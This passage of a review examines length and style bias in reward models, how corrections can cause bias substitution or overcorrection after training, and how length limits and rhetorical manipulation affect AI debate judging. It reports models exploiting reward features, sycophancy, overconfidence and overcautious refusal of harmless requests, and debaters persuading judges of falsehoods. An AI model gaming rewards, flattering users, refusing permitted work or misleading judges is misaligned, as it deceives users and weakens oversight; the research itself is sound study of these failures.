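Tests with known right answers avoid this problem. RM-Bench includes answers with deliberately inserted factual errors, and code and mathematics whose correctness the benchmark's designers could check. The more stylish answer is the right one in its "easy" pairs and the wrong one in its "hard" pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested two reward models on RM-Bench using the per-character penalty, the fitted curve, and their own neuron-editing method.

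| Reward model and correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, edited neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
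| FsfairX, edited neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

With the fitted curve, GRM does about equally well on easy and hard pairs, which is what a correction should achieve. FsfairX is overcorrected. It now does much better when the right answer is the plain one, so its bias toward style has become a bias against it. Its overall accuracy is the same as before, so checking only that number would miss the change.

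The curve may be too steep because it pools answers to different prompts. If long answers occur mostly on prompts where every answer scores well, the curve will overstate how much length affects the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

Correcting for length can also make reward models worse at judging mathematics. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied *process* reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The models chose the best of 16 solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems. The fitted curve lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 39.0% for solutions written by Llama 3 70B, and by 6.9 and 7.4 points for two smaller models. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method lowered it by between 1.8 and 6 points. *CoLD*'s own correction, which combines a penalty with a trained estimate of the bias, raised it by between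 0.2 and 4.4 points. Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Length is therefore some evidence of correctness here.

### Letting the prompt decide

Bu and colleagues' remedy is to keep the length score and let the prompt decide how much it counts. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,g(x,y)$$

where *q* and *g* are quality and length scores, as in *ODIN*, and *p* is a weight that a third head calculates from the prompt alone. A request to "explain like I'm five" could get a high weight and a narrow factual question a low one. Training teaches all three heads together. It rewards *q* and *g* for predicting the annotators' choices separately as well as jointly, and pushes *q* away from length.

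On WebGPT, this method gave the best accuracy of the four models, with far fewer errors than the uncorrected model on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Bu and colleagues then trained language models on the different rewards. The model trained on balanced data gave answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, which is another sign of overcorrection. The model trained on the adaptive reward averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected reward. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the uncorrected model's 28%.

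The adaptive reward model wasn't always more accurate than the uncorrected one. It was 1.2 points less accurate with Llama 3 8B as the starting point and 0.3 points less accurate with a larger version of the original model, though it still beat the other two corrections in both cases. It was also 1.7 points less accurate on Stack.

Setting the weight on length separately for each prompt is better than using one weight for all prompts, because the bicycle question may deserve a longer answer than the egg question. But the model learns these weights from the annotators' choices. If annotators liked long answers to a certain kind of prompt only because those answers looked thorough, the third head will learn to reward length there, and the bias will return looking like a legitimate preference.

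### Removing length inside the reward model

Other corrections change the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in these activations that represents verbosity. They take correct answers to school mathematics problems and have a language model write a wordier version of each. They then subtract the average activation for the concise answers from the average for the wordy ones and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction **p**, they remove it from any activation **h** by

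$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The score then comes from $\mathbf{h}'$, which has no component along **p**. Because both versions are correct, **p** should contain less information about quality than a curve fitted to whatever answers are available.

In their test, each reward model compares a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one that is either concise, at about 171 words, or wordy, at about 477. A sound reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several leading newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes choosing the concise wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have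 overcorrected. A reward model can reasonably penalize padding in mathematics, but the penalty should not be so large that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on a broader benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31. So a model's scores can correlate positively with length across many prompts even if the model penalizes wordiness among equally correct answers. A correlation alone, such as the 0.533 from December 2025, can't establish how biased a reward model is or whether it favors longer or shorter answers.

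Average accuracy on that benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant loss, but their test allowed a fall of up to 5 points. That is generous, since only about 5 points separate the top five reward models. When the reward models ranked 64 answers to the same prompt, removing the direction reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than Huang, Qiu and colleagues' curve gave.

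The same technique works for some features of tone. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing a direction for hedging reduced this drop. The technique failed for agreement with the user. The five models sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses, possibly because reward models have no separate direction for flattery.

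Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida edit individual neurons. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fix these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values $m^*$ and compare two answers by

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

The paper describes this as a controlled direct effect, the same quantity that style control aims to estimate, with the neurons as the mediator. Most of these neurons were in the model's early layers.

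Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but in the RM-Bench results it does so mainly by changing very little. GRM still scores 39 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, and FsfairX 40 points lower. Fixing a neuron that correlates with length has the same problem as subtracting a curve, because the neuron may respond to something useful that long answers tend to contain.

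### Testing preference models with style control

A reward model that no longer favors long answers will score poorly on a test whose labels favor them. This complicated Wang, Lin and colleagues' attempt to find out whether preference models improve with scale. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With more training data, all of them got better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and the largest also improved on questions with known answers. But on tests based on people's or GPT-4's preferences, more data did not improve their scores, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

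To separate style from content, they added Chatbot Arena's four style features to the test. If *D* is the difference between the two answers' rewards and **z** holds their differences on those features, the predicted log-odds are

$$R = \alpha D + \boldsymbol{\beta}^\top \mathbf{z}$$

They fitted α and the style coefficients **β** to the test's own labels, then compared the resulting loss with the loss when **β** was zero. An arena uses such terms to remove the effect of style from a model's rating. Here the terms add the annotators' style preferences, so that a reward model isn't penalized for lacking them.

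Controlling for style made a substantial difference for Chatbot Arena's votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with model size and training data. It barely mattered for HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed specific guidelines. With this control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, although it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang, Lin and colleagues call an open question.

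They take the growing difference as a sign that larger models rely less on style, which fits the falling correlation between those models' verdicts and length. But the control is also lenient. If annotators preferred an answer because it was more complete, the length term can account for that preference too, and a reward model that did not detect the missing content would be penalised only slightly. HelpSteer2 is the more reassuring test here, because careful labelling left little for the style terms to explain.

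## What happens when a model is trained on a corrected reward

Developers mostly test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, such as RewardBench or RM-Bench. They then train a language model on the corrected reward, and that model writes new answers that nobody has tested the correction on. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting a reward for one feature can push the trained model towards another feature, an effect they call *reward bias substitution*.

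### Why a correction can fail after training

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If training runs to its optimum, the new probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 2, an answer that scores 2 points more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to that other answer, as it was before. What the trained model writes therefore depends on the starting model's habits as well as on the reward.

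Suppose a reward gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence, and the developer corrects it by removing the length term exactly. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If both features follow a bell curve and β = 2, the formulas in Lamparth and colleagues' appendix imply that the original reward raises average confidence by (1 + ρ)/2 standard deviations and the corrected reward raises it by 1/2.

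| ρ in the starting model | Length, original reward | Length, corrected reward | Confidence, original reward | Confidence, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |

With ρ = −0.5, the starting model's longer answers tend to be hedged, so the original reward limits confidence by favoring length. Removing the length term doubles confidence. With ρ = +0.5, longer answers tend to be confident, so the same correction makes the model less confident. Training for confidence still lengthens its answers by a quarter of a standard deviation, even though the reward no longer favors length.

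Now suppose length and confidence are unrelated in the developer's test answers. The corrected reward then has no correlation with length on the test set, whichever starting model the developer trains. The test scores are identical in all three rows.

Lamparth and colleagues describe the process as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another. In this example, though, the reward for confidence never changes, and confidence rises only if it was negatively correlated with length in the starting model's answers.

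### The possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether any off-target feature changed. A feature counts as off-target only if the researcher has labeled it *spurious*, meaning irrelevant to quality once the other features are known.

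| True quality | Off-target features unchanged | An off-target feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This is a narrower meaning of "overcorrection" than the usual one, since it excludes every case in which an off-target feature moved too.

"Substitution" is a misleading name for part of the right-hand column, because a decrease in an off-target feature counts as well as an increase. A length correction that improved the answers and also made the model less overconfident would count as a "contaminated" success, though most developers would welcome both changes. In the example of harmful substitution that Lamparth and colleagues use in their main proof, the off-target feature falls.

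The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to fit the correction. In one simulation, the reward rose with length along a curve, so its slope differed between short and long answers. Moving the average length of the answers used for fitting by 1.5 standard deviations changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

### What a fixed test set cannot establish

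Lamparth and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the example. They construct four starting models and use the same reward model, correction and test set with each. Every score that anyone could compute from the test set, including accuracy, win rate and correlation with length, is the same in all four cases, even if they knew the true quality of every test answer. Yet training leads to success in one case and to contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection in the others.

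The four starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other features of their answers. Removing the reward for length raises accuracy if a model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, and lowers it if they tend to be more accurate.

The proof uses a reward that adds up three features with roughly bell-shaped distributions, and assumes that training reaches its exact optimum. These assumptions are acceptable because the theorem only has to show that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted the results of optimization fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it guided reinforcement learning. A good test score is therefore useful evidence, but it can't guarantee that a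 correction works.

The theorem also requires the test answers to differ from what the starting model writes. A developer who draws them from the starting model and knows β can estimate what the trained model will do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works badly when training favors answers that the starting model rarely produces, since the sample will contain too few of them.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β, so the model moves further from its starting point. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, and this alone can change the outcome of training.

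The second theorem is that a researcher can determine the correct label by measuring true quality and every off-target feature in the answers of both trained models. This nearly restates the definitions, because the labels depend on exactly those measurements. It also assumes that the researcher can measure true quality and has a complete list of off-target features. A developer who could easily measure true quality would have much less need for a reward model.

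Still, Lamparth and colleagues give sound practical advice, which is to train briefly on the corrected reward, or use it to select answers, with at least two different starting models. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate the trained model's own answers, so the first theorem doesn't apply to them, but neither reports what happened to off-target features.

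### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using a recent reward model from Skywork. The training method, GRPO, here has the model write four answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The correction was the fixed penalty per token described earlier, in this case λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting, each with a different random seed, for 600 steps.

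They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
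| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Confidence higher when right (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers dropped under pressure | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The AUROC row gives the chance that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. The last row measures sycophancy as how often the model drops a right answer when the user pushes back.

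The strongest penalty damaged the models trained with it, and testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed this. Models trained without a penalty stayed close to the starting model in accuracy and confidence, so the penalty, not the training itself, caused the damage. This is better evidence than any correlation between published scores, because the experimenters changed only the penalty.

It is less clear that substitution caused the damage. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but rising confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that increase. Falling accuracy accounts for the other 0.15. Hedging less would make a model sound more confident, but it's hard to see why it would make the model get facts wrong, such as the capital of a country.

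The reward model's bias toward confident answers is a plausible cause of the smaller change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that models tend to write more when they are uncertain, that a length penalty discourages this hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. But they measured confidence as a stated probability on trivia questions, whereas the reward model scored ordinary answers to everyday prompts. They did not test whether those answers became more assertive, or whether the reward model caused the change. They also did not check whether the models refused more questions, though they think this unlikely.

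Overcorrection would explain much of the table. With λ = 4, the penalty brought answers back to about the starting model's length, and the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. The clear damage came with λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues may be right that the result at λ = 4 is unclear because they used only four seeds. The interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is also very wide, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

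Whether these results count as overcorrection depends partly on whether confidence is a spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues treat it as spurious. But when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models trained without a penalty were more confident in the right answer 72% of the time, so confidence was informative, at least across different questions. If it counts as a useful feature, the results are overcorrection by definition.

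A developer facing substitution might add a second correction for confidence, while one facing overcorrection should weaken the length penalty. To test for overcorrection, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying fractions of the correction and checking whether any of them improves quality. If a weaker version helps, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removes something useful at every strength. Comparing the three values of λ is a rough version of this test, but the experiment did not measure how helpful the shorter answers were on the everyday prompts used in training, so it is unknown whether λ = 4 was an improvement.

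The experiment covered one small language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and capped training answers at 256 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues cite a re-test of a fixed length penalty on three other models, in which win rates still fell late in training and the models became overcautious and refused too much. That comparison was qualitative and gave no refusal rate for models trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an independent audit of the same Skywork reward model. It found ten features that the model rewarded but a strong AI judge disliked, including invented details and triple spaces between words, so training could exploit much besides length.

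### Correlation across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections. One is Huang, Qiu and colleagues' fitted curve, and the other removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest. This *best-of-N* selection is a stand-in for training that takes less compute, since training also favors whatever the reward model scores highly.

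The curve worked by the usual measure, as the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval answers together. But the reward model only chooses between answers to the same prompt, and the results were different within prompts. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the corrected reward model's choices beat the uncorrected one's after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length.

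| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With fitted curve | With direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
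| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With the curve, all four newer reward models preferred shorter answers to the same prompt, including three that had preferred longer ones before. Both results can be true because the curve pools answers to different prompts, the weakness mentioned earlier. Here is a made-up case with two prompts and two answers to each:

| Prompt | Tokens | Original score | Corrected score |
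|---|---|---|---|
| Name a river in France | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Name a river in France | 200 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Plan a week in France | 500 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Plan a week in France | 600 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Before the correction, when two answers to the same prompt differ by 100 tokens, the longer one scores 0.1 points higher. A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.5 points per 100 tokens, mostly because the travel plans are longer and score higher. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation between length and score to exactly zero. But it removes five times as much for each extra token as length had added within a prompt, so the longer answer to each prompt now loses by 0.4 points.

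The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Subtracting the curve left all five reward models favoring longer answers to the same problem, and the four newer ones had a stronger correlation with length than before. Harder problems probably lead to longer solutions with lower scores. A curve fitted across problems would then slope downward, and subtracting it would reward length. The Allen model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the accuracy of the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

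To fix this, Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the correction. In the French example, this gives a slope of 0.1 per 100 tokens, and the two answers to each prompt get equal corrected scores.

These results give another reason to distrust correlations computed across prompts, but they are weaker evidence that the curve makes answers worse. Of the five reward models tested on AlpacaEval, the curve helped two, hurt two and made no clear difference to one, and every win rate stayed within 2 points of parity. Removing the direction did better overall, but it hurt the Allen model more than the curve did. Lamparth and Fein helped propose removing the direction, and they ran the curve at its default strength, though its designers let users tune it. Nobody measured off-target features in this re-test, so we can't tell from it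 whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues looked through 30 papers on correcting rewards for evidence that would establish success by their standard. They found none with enough.

In five papers, true quality fell in at least one setting. Two of them are counted because their methods did worse with some reward models in the best-of-64 re-test. Another two are counted because quality fell with balanced training data, which one of them included only as a baseline for its own method. Twelve entries report better results after training or selection but do not track enough off-target features. The rest don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. For example, Li and colleagues tested their mutual-information method on length, sycophancy and formatting, and report better performance after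 training. The survey classes the method as undetermined because the benchmark gains can't be separated from the effect of removing the bias.

The survey shows that developers have not been checking their corrections, but it does not show that the corrections fail. It both set the standard and classified the papers against it, and hardly any of the papers could have met the standard because it was published after them. The survey's most useful finding is that none of the 30 papers measured the trained model's confidence.

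Substitution requires features that tend to occur together, so Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and flattery. They used 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Answers that an AI judge labeled as endorsing the poster's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval: 109 to 140), after controlling for the model and the post. Six of the eight models wrote longer answers on average when they did not endorse the poster's behavior.

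One explanation is that telling people they were wrong takes more words than agreeing with them. If so, a length penalty could favor flattery. But the link between flattery and length depends on how one measures flattery. When the researchers instead used each model's separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, the difference was only 15 characters, and the interval just included zero. The length penalty in the training experiment also produced no clear change in sycophancy, although that test measured whether models gave in under pressure, which is a different behavior.

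The direction of the link also varies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to exploit a reward for wordiness made it more sycophantic. Cutting length might therefore reduce sycophancy in one system and increase it in another, as in the example with two features.

### Corrections published in September 2026

*BiasReducer* (2026) edited a reward model and used it both to select answers and to train two language models, one of them the same Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Verbosity and sycophancy both fell and answer quality held up, so reducing one bias evidently doesn't have to increase another. This doesn't contradict the training experiment, however, because a fall in two biases is no evidence about a third, such as overconfidence.

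*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives a clearer example of a length correction with a side effect. The researchers reweighted a reward model's training data to make it rely less on style, using two versions of the target. The simpler version raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 14.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the more detailed one. But it acted as an "overenthusiastic" correction for length and did much worse on a test for refusing harmless requests, where Lamparth and colleagues report that accuracy on the easy part fell by 44 points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

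The researchers caught this problem on a fixed test set, without training a language model. By the first theorem, no test set can catch every failure, but a varied one can still catch many, and it costs far less than a training run. Developers would do well to run such tests first and train models only with the corrections that pass.

No list of features is complete, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a perfect result would show only that the model hadn't substituted one measured feature for another. They also compare only averages, so they would miss a model that became overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

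Another approach is to limit how much a model can gain from any feature, whether or not anyone has named it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a model that predicts how well an answer will do, as the reward. When the reward was the critic's score, the strength of the correction determined which way the model drifted. The researchers then replaced the score with a simple pass or fail, so that scoring further above the cutoff earned nothing more. Answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps. Accuracy was lower than with the raw score, which had produced the best result in the study. But answer length had also changed in the raw-score runs, and the researchers could not tell what the model had learned.

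## Length limits and rhetorical style in debate judging

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI models in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The idea depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. If judges favor the longer or more polished argument, they will sometimes pick the wrong answer, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn to write such arguments.

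Debate experimenters usually cap the length of speeches and balance the order of speakers before the judge reads anything, whereas arena operators adjust the votes afterwards. Fixing the length is easier to justify in a debate than in an arena because a debate speech is useful only for helping the judge find the right answer. A word limit therefore does harm only if it makes judges less accurate, and experimenters who know the right answers can check whether it does.

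### Word limits

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quote as verified or unverified. Without a debate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge answered 48% of the questions correctly and human judges answered 60%. After reading a debate, GPT-4 Turbo answered 76% correctly and human judges answered 88%.

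Early on, Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether their debaters were improving, because revising a speech in response to criticism raised a debater's win rate but also made the speech longer. They therefore ran a tournament in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 wrote speeches of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4 Turbo judged them. Ratings rose with length. They call this a verbosity bias, but the ratings alone don't establish one, because a 300-word speech has room for more evidence.

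They responded by asking for 100 words in the prompt and using a program to reject any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. To have enough speeches left, the program generated three candidates for every one it needed. If too few passed, it used rejected ones, shortening those that were too long and visibly marking where it had cut them off. A consultant, who argued for one answer without an opponent, could write 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words over three rounds in either format.

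Cutting a speech at the word limit can remove the conclusion of an argument or half of a quote, and the marker showing the cut may make the speech look careless. This probably affected Claude more than GPT-4 Turbo, because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed close to the target. The limit also treats evidence and rhetoric alike. GPT-4 Turbo judged most accurately when debaters could only quote and least accurately when they could only argue, so separate limits for verified quotes and the debaters' own words would make sense.

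Human judges seem to have lost little from the short speeches. Of 16 judges surveyed, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. The researchers then tried speeches of 80–110 words and of 300–350 words. Across all their experiments with people, which also varied the models and prompts, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates where the judge didn't ask questions. The debated questions differed between experiments, so a small effect of length could have gone unnoticed. A few well-chosen quotes could also settle these questions, while a dispute about a mathematical proof might need much more room.

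Speeches can still differ in length under the limit. A 150-word speech is more than twice as long as a 70-word one, a difference of 0.36 on Chatbot Arena's relative measure.

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating many speeches and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, but less accurate when they heard only a consultant. The length cap applied throughout, so length can't explain much of the gain in persuasiveness. The debate result, the paper's main one, is encouraging for length limits because the remaining ways to persuade, with length capped and quotes checked, helped the true side more than the false one. It is unknown whether the same would have happened without the cap.

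### Limits from 30 to 300 words

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, varied the maximum length of the debaters' answers from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a false answer as forcefully and emotionally as it could, and a third chose between the two answers and rated its confidence. Both debaters always had the same limit, and five small open models each took all three roles.

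Most of the judges did best with limits of 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral 7B got worse, Phi-4 stayed about the same, and two others got gradually worse up to 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little detail for a judge to tell truth from confident falsehood, and that long ones give the persuader more room for emotional appeals.

Their measure is a weighted error rate:

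$$\frac{\text{total confidence in wrong verdicts}}{\text{total confidence in all verdicts}}$$

Suppose a judge gets two questions right with a confidence of 0.8 each and two wrong with a confidence of 0.4 each. The ordinary error rate is 50%, but the confidence-weighted rate is 0.8/2.4, or 33%. The dip at 90 to 120 words could therefore mean that judges made fewer mistakes at that length, or that they were less sure of the mistakes they made.

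This test doesn't establish 100 words as the right length for debates in general, because neither side could reply to the other and rebuttals need space too. Also, only the side defending the falsehood was told to persuade. The test therefore shows how well a plainly stated truth fares against an emotional falsehood at various lengths, but it can't separate the effect of emotional language from the effect of being wrong.

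### Four manipulations in detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four short detective stories. For each story, they made one plain debate and 16 in which one side used one of four rhetorical manipulations, with two variants of each manipulation for each side. Each of 369 people read one of the 68 debates and chose a suspect.

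Call the side that speaks first A, and let *X* be 1 if A uses the manipulation, −1 if B does, and 0 in a plain debate. The regression is

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X)$$

This has the same form as an arena's style control, but it has a large advantage because the experimenters decided which side would use the manipulation. *X* therefore can't be a sign that one side had the better case.

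The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. They predict that A wins 69.3% of verdicts when A uses the manipulation and 52.0% when B does, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report half of that difference, 8.6 points (95% interval: 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift toward the manipulating side.

The plain debates fit this model poorly. A won 70.8% of them, more than the 66.9% it actually won when it used a manipulation. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the manipulations helped B a great deal but didn't help A. Only 72 people read plain debates, so this could easily be chance, but it means the evidence for the 8.6 points comes from comparing manipulated debates with each other.

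| Manipulation | What the manipulating side did | Shift (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact | 9.2 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | Wrote a longer speech with an additional reason | 11.1 | 0.052 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own. Verbosity had the largest estimate, with an interval from −0.8 to 22.3, but the study found no evidence that the four effects differ from one another.

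The verbosity result is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained more evidence. The plain speaker gave one reason for suspecting someone, while the verbose speaker added a second, based on different facts from the story, and explained why it mattered. In the researchers' illustration, the plain version mentions muddy footprints, and the verbose one adds a broken latch and a sighting of the suspect near the gate. A sensible judge should find two reasons more convincing than one, so the 11.1 points combine the effect of length with the effect of more evidence. A third version, padded to the same length without a new reason, would have separated the two effects.

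Without verbosity, the other three shifts average 7.8 points. If the three estimates are roughly independent, the interval for that average is about 1.5 to 14, so the overall finding probably doesn't depend on the additional evidence. Jargon isolates the effect of presentation best, because fallacies change the reasoning as well as the wording.

The way the debates were selected also makes the effects larger than they would be for typical jargon or verbosity. Before showing a manipulated debate to people, the researchers gave it to six LLM judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulating side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. In the published verdicts, these six judges sided with the verbose speaker 73 times out of 96, or 26 points above an even split. The 11-point figure for human judges is a better guide because they took no part in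 the selection.

Khan and colleagues' selection of speeches is less of a flaw if the question is what trained debaters might do, because a debater that learns from verdicts keeps whatever works in much the same way. But training would give both debaters the same incentive, and none of the 68 debates had manipulations on both sides. If both debaters used jargon, its effects might cancel out.

### Speaking first and speaking last

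Judges in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. That side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. The effect of speaking order is therefore not fully separated from differences between the stories, although Liu and colleagues say that their balanced design lets them estimate it without confounding.

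Votes from a website that publishes the stories help a little. In the table below, the readers' column shows what share of the two suspects' guilty votes went to the culprit. The last column covers only the debate judges who explained their choice.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Readers of the full story | Debate judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 84% | 72% |
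| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |

Readers found the first two stories about equally easy and the last two about equally hard. In each pair, debate judges did much worse on the story where the debater accusing the culprit spoke second. So speaking first probably helped, perhaps because the first speaker introduced the case to people who knew nothing about it. Four stories are too few to estimate how much it helped, and running each debate in both orders would have been a better test.

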